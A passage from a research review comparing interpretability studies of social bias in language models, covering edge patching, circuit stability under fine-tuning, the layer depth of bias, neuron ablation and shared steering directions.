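Replacing the top edges reduced the bias score two to four times as much as replacing random ones, so the ranking does contain information about what influences that score. But the HellaSwag score fell by about the same amount in both cases. Prama and colleagues proposed that greater damage from the bias edges than from random ones would indicate that bias and language ability are entangled. Their results show that replacing 1% of a model's active edges in this way ruins the model, whether or not the edges are linked to bias, so they don't meet that standard.

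Perplexity on ordinary text confirms that patching severely damaged the models' predictions. Patching the random edges in GPT-2 small raised perplexity by about 1.6 million, and patching the top edges in Llama 3 raised it by about 101,000. For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257. Disruption this severe can lower the probability of positive words along with that of other words. Prama and colleagues acknowledge that the disruption may explain some of the fall in bias, and they present patching as a diagnostic rather than a way to remove bias.

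#### Fine-tuning with and without a change in edges

Stability varied between models. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 92% of its 300 top edges for "we" prompts and 88% for "they" prompts. Llama 2 kept only 2% for "we", and GPT-2 large kept only 10% for "they". Chandna and colleagues had found noticeable changes in GPT-2 small after the same kind of training, so even one model's stability depends on the prompts, the measure or the details of the training.

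Prama and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to reduce the difference between the groups. In GPT-2 small, 98% of the top edges stayed the same. They take this to mean that training can reduce the bias without changing which edges matter most. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the same edges can carry different information. In the Shakespeare result of Chandna and colleagues, the edges changed but the bias reportedly did not. Given both results, a list of edges is a poor guide to whether a model is still biased.

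### Early layers or late layers?

If biases had fixed places in a model, two studies of the same model should find them at roughly the same depth. Here are the layers, counted from 0, where Chandna's and Prama's teams found the most important edges.

| Model | Chandna and colleagues | Prama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 2 to 6 | From 4, with a peak at 8 and 9 |
| GPT-2 large, 36 layers | 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 | From 18, with a peak near 25 |
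| Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | 0 to 11, 30 and 31 | 16 to 23, with a peak at 20 |

In Llama 2, the two sets of layers don't overlap. Both studies used the same model, so a difference in models can't explain this. The different biases they examined may explain it, but the studies also used different measures and replacements and counted edges differently. Chandna and colleagues counted 1,592,881 edges in Llama 2, and Prama and colleagues counted 542,257. The smaller number results from giving each attention head one input instead of three and leaving out edges within a layer. Both teams tried every combination of measure and replacement, but compared only how closely the circuits matched the full model. Either team could have learned more by also reporting the layers found with each combination.

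#### The position of the patch

Some other disagreements have a simpler explanation. *What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) repeated the neuron experiment of Vig and colleagues on GPT-2 small and on versions trained to be less biased or to detect toxic comments. In all of them, the effects were concentrated in the word embeddings and the first layers, where the changed word enters the model, as it did in the original experiment.

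The attention heads were less consistent. The top heads were in layer 0 of the original model, in layers 1 and 5 of a version trained on text with the genders swapped, and in layer 10 of a version trained to detect toxicity. Jeoung and Diesner compared only the top three heads in each model, so small changes in ranking could explain some of the differences.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* shows how early and late parts of a model can both matter for the same bias. In these search models, patching the gendered word had an effect from the start, because the word's embedding already carries gender. In models that summarise a document at a single token, this effect then faded as the effect at the summary token grew. A few attention heads in the last two layers collected the information. Whether a researcher would call the bias early or late could therefore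 depend on which of the two tokens they examined.

This fits the language models too. Prakash and Lee found gender in the early MLP layers when they patched the occupation word, while Chintam and colleagues found late attention heads when they intervened at the last word. But position doesn't explain everything, since gender had its strongest effect near the middle of the model in the clinical study by Ahsan and colleagues.

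The late heads in the search models also matched words in the query to words in the document, so they were not a dedicated gender circuit either. Replacing their outputs with averages reduced most differences between versions of a document, but not the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions. In those cases, the neutral word often appeared in the query, as "partner" does in "when is a partner too tall?", so the neutral document matched the query better.

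#### The measuring point inside a neuron

The layer where a bias appears strongest can depend on which activation is measured, even with the same model and prompts. *Fairness Pruning* (Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López, 2026) compared activations for prompts such as "The [Black/Asian] neighbor knocked on the door" in three models with one to three billion parameters, in English and Spanish, for five protected attributes. Each neuron in these models multiplies two values, one of which acts as a gate for the other. The average difference in the product was largest in the final layer for all 30 combinations of model, language and attribute. The difference in either value before the multiplication often peaked in the middle layers. For physical appearance in Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the gate values differed most in layer 4 of 16.

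The score is the average absolute difference between a neuron's activations on the two prompts. It isn't adjusted for the usual size of activations in each layer, so a layer with larger activations will tend to score higher. Like a probe, it can't show whether the output depends on the neuron.

In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) did measure an effect on the output and still found most bias neurons in the last layers. They gave the models sentences such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron widened the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the highest-scoring neurons were in the top two of its 32 layers. But neurons for disability bias were concentrated in early layers, including the first two. The method was the same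 for each bias, so that difference must come from the sentences or the bias itself.

Differences in method are therefore a well-supported explanation for much of the disagreement about depth, since changing the measuring point alone moved the peak within one model. The disability result suggests that the task also matters. There is less evidence that models differ in where they produce the same bias, because few studies have compared models while holding everything else constant.

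### Shared neurons and small edits

Chandna and colleagues found little or no overlap between the edges for nationality and gender bias, and a second search using SAE features gave a similar result. They conclude that different biases have mostly separate circuits. But adding "As expected" to the prompts changed most of the important edges even within nationality bias. The nationality and profession prompts also have entirely different structures, so low overlap between their edges is weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

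Studies that used similar prompts for every bias found more overlap. Martra and colleagues report Jaccard indices of 0.204 to 0.324 between the top 1% of neurons for different attributes in the two Llama models, and interpret this as mostly separate circuits. But for two sets of equal size, those values mean that 34 to 49% of the neurons in each set are also in the other, compared with about 1% by chance. Gamboa and colleagues found that 11 to 81% of the top 500 neurons were the same for two kinds of bias. The overlap between two languages was only 7 to 31%, which again suggests that the form of the prompt has a large influence.

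Both studies also switched neurons off. Martra and colleagues set between 1 and 40 neurons to zero in Llama 3.2 1B, which kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on general tests. They conclude that bias and general abilities use separable circuits. This seems to contradict the claim that bias circuits are entangled with everything else, but they edited at most 40 of 131,072 neurons. The edits also had little effect on the bias. The overall score on ambiguous BBQ questions was 1.70% before the edits and between 1.35% and 2.15% after them.

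Switching off 20 neurons that responded to religion in Llama 3.2 3B did have a large effect. It lowered the religion score from 6.00% to 1.50% on ambiguous questions, and from 3.84% to −1.67% on disambiguated ones, where the direction of the bias reversed. But the general tests for this model covered only the edits to five religion neurons and to 20 race neurons, so they don't show whether the most effective edit reduced general performance.

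Switching off more neurons could also make the bias worse. In the 1B model, switching off five religion neurons lowered the ambiguous score from 5.33% to 3.67%, while switching off 40 raised it to 6.67%. Martra and colleagues explain that the score they use to select neurons ignores the direction of a neuron's effect, so the selected neurons include some that increase the bias and some that reduce it.

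Gamboa and colleagues selected neurons that increase the gap, and their edits had much larger effects. The BBQ bias score fell by 85% in Llama 3.1 8B, 26% in Olmo 3 7B and 22% in Gemma 3 4B, while accuracy on general knowledge fell by 10.3, 1.5 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Editing neurons selected for being mainly active on biased text reduced bias by only 20%, 5% and 1%, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. But some of the improvement in Llama may come from general damage, because a model that picks randomly between the two groups also gets a BBQ bias score near zero.

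### A shared direction behind changing circuits

These results don't rule out a stable mechanism for a bias, because edges may be the wrong place to look for it. Many edges write to the same residual stream. If different edges add the same information about a person's group, the direction that represents this information can stay the same while the edges that supply it vary with the prompt.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) studied toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than group bias. It searched for a circuit for each behaviour in Gemma 2 2B twice, using a different random sample of examples each time. The Jaccard index between the two circuits' edges was 0.765 for toxicity and 0.579 for sycophancy. The steering directions built from the circuits were much more alike, with average cosine similarities of 0.898 and 0.969, and they changed the model's behaviour by similar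 amounts. Each direction is an average over many features, so it depends little on which edges the search selects. But repeating the search on a second sample of similar examples is an easier test of stability than rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model.

The best evidence of a common source for gender bias comes from the input embeddings. In *Taking a Step Back*, Van der Wal (2026) removed the embedding directions that a simple classifier could use to predict gender. In an LSTM, an older kind of language model, this reduced bias in later representations with little harm to the model's predictions. The effect was similar but weaker in two small transformers. The first round of removal mainly reduced male bias, and it took more than two rounds to reduce both male and female bias. Van der Wal cautions that the link between embeddings and later bias may depend on the measure, the model,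 the task and the stage of training.

Models' behaviour can be more stable than their circuit edges seem to be. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025) measured how strongly four models associated 40 occupations with male or female pronouns. The pattern across occupations was nearly the same in ordinary next-word prediction as in prompts with or without examples, with correlations of at least 0.94. For Mistral and Falcon, the correlation between the base model and its instruction-tuned version was above 0.98. The bias can still shrink when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 8B, its average size fell from 36.9% to 27.8% when the researchers asked the question directly.

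Either a shared direction or several unrelated circuits that learned the same stereotypes from the same text could explain this consistency. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to find a direction with one set of prompts, remove it, and check whether this also reduces the bias on reworded prompts and after unrelated fine-tuning. For race, Karvonen and Marks's directions worked on new kinds of hiring prompts, but Nguyen and Tan's subspace did not transfer reliably. Neither Chandna's nor Prama's team tested a direction, so "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" may use different edges to carry the same information.
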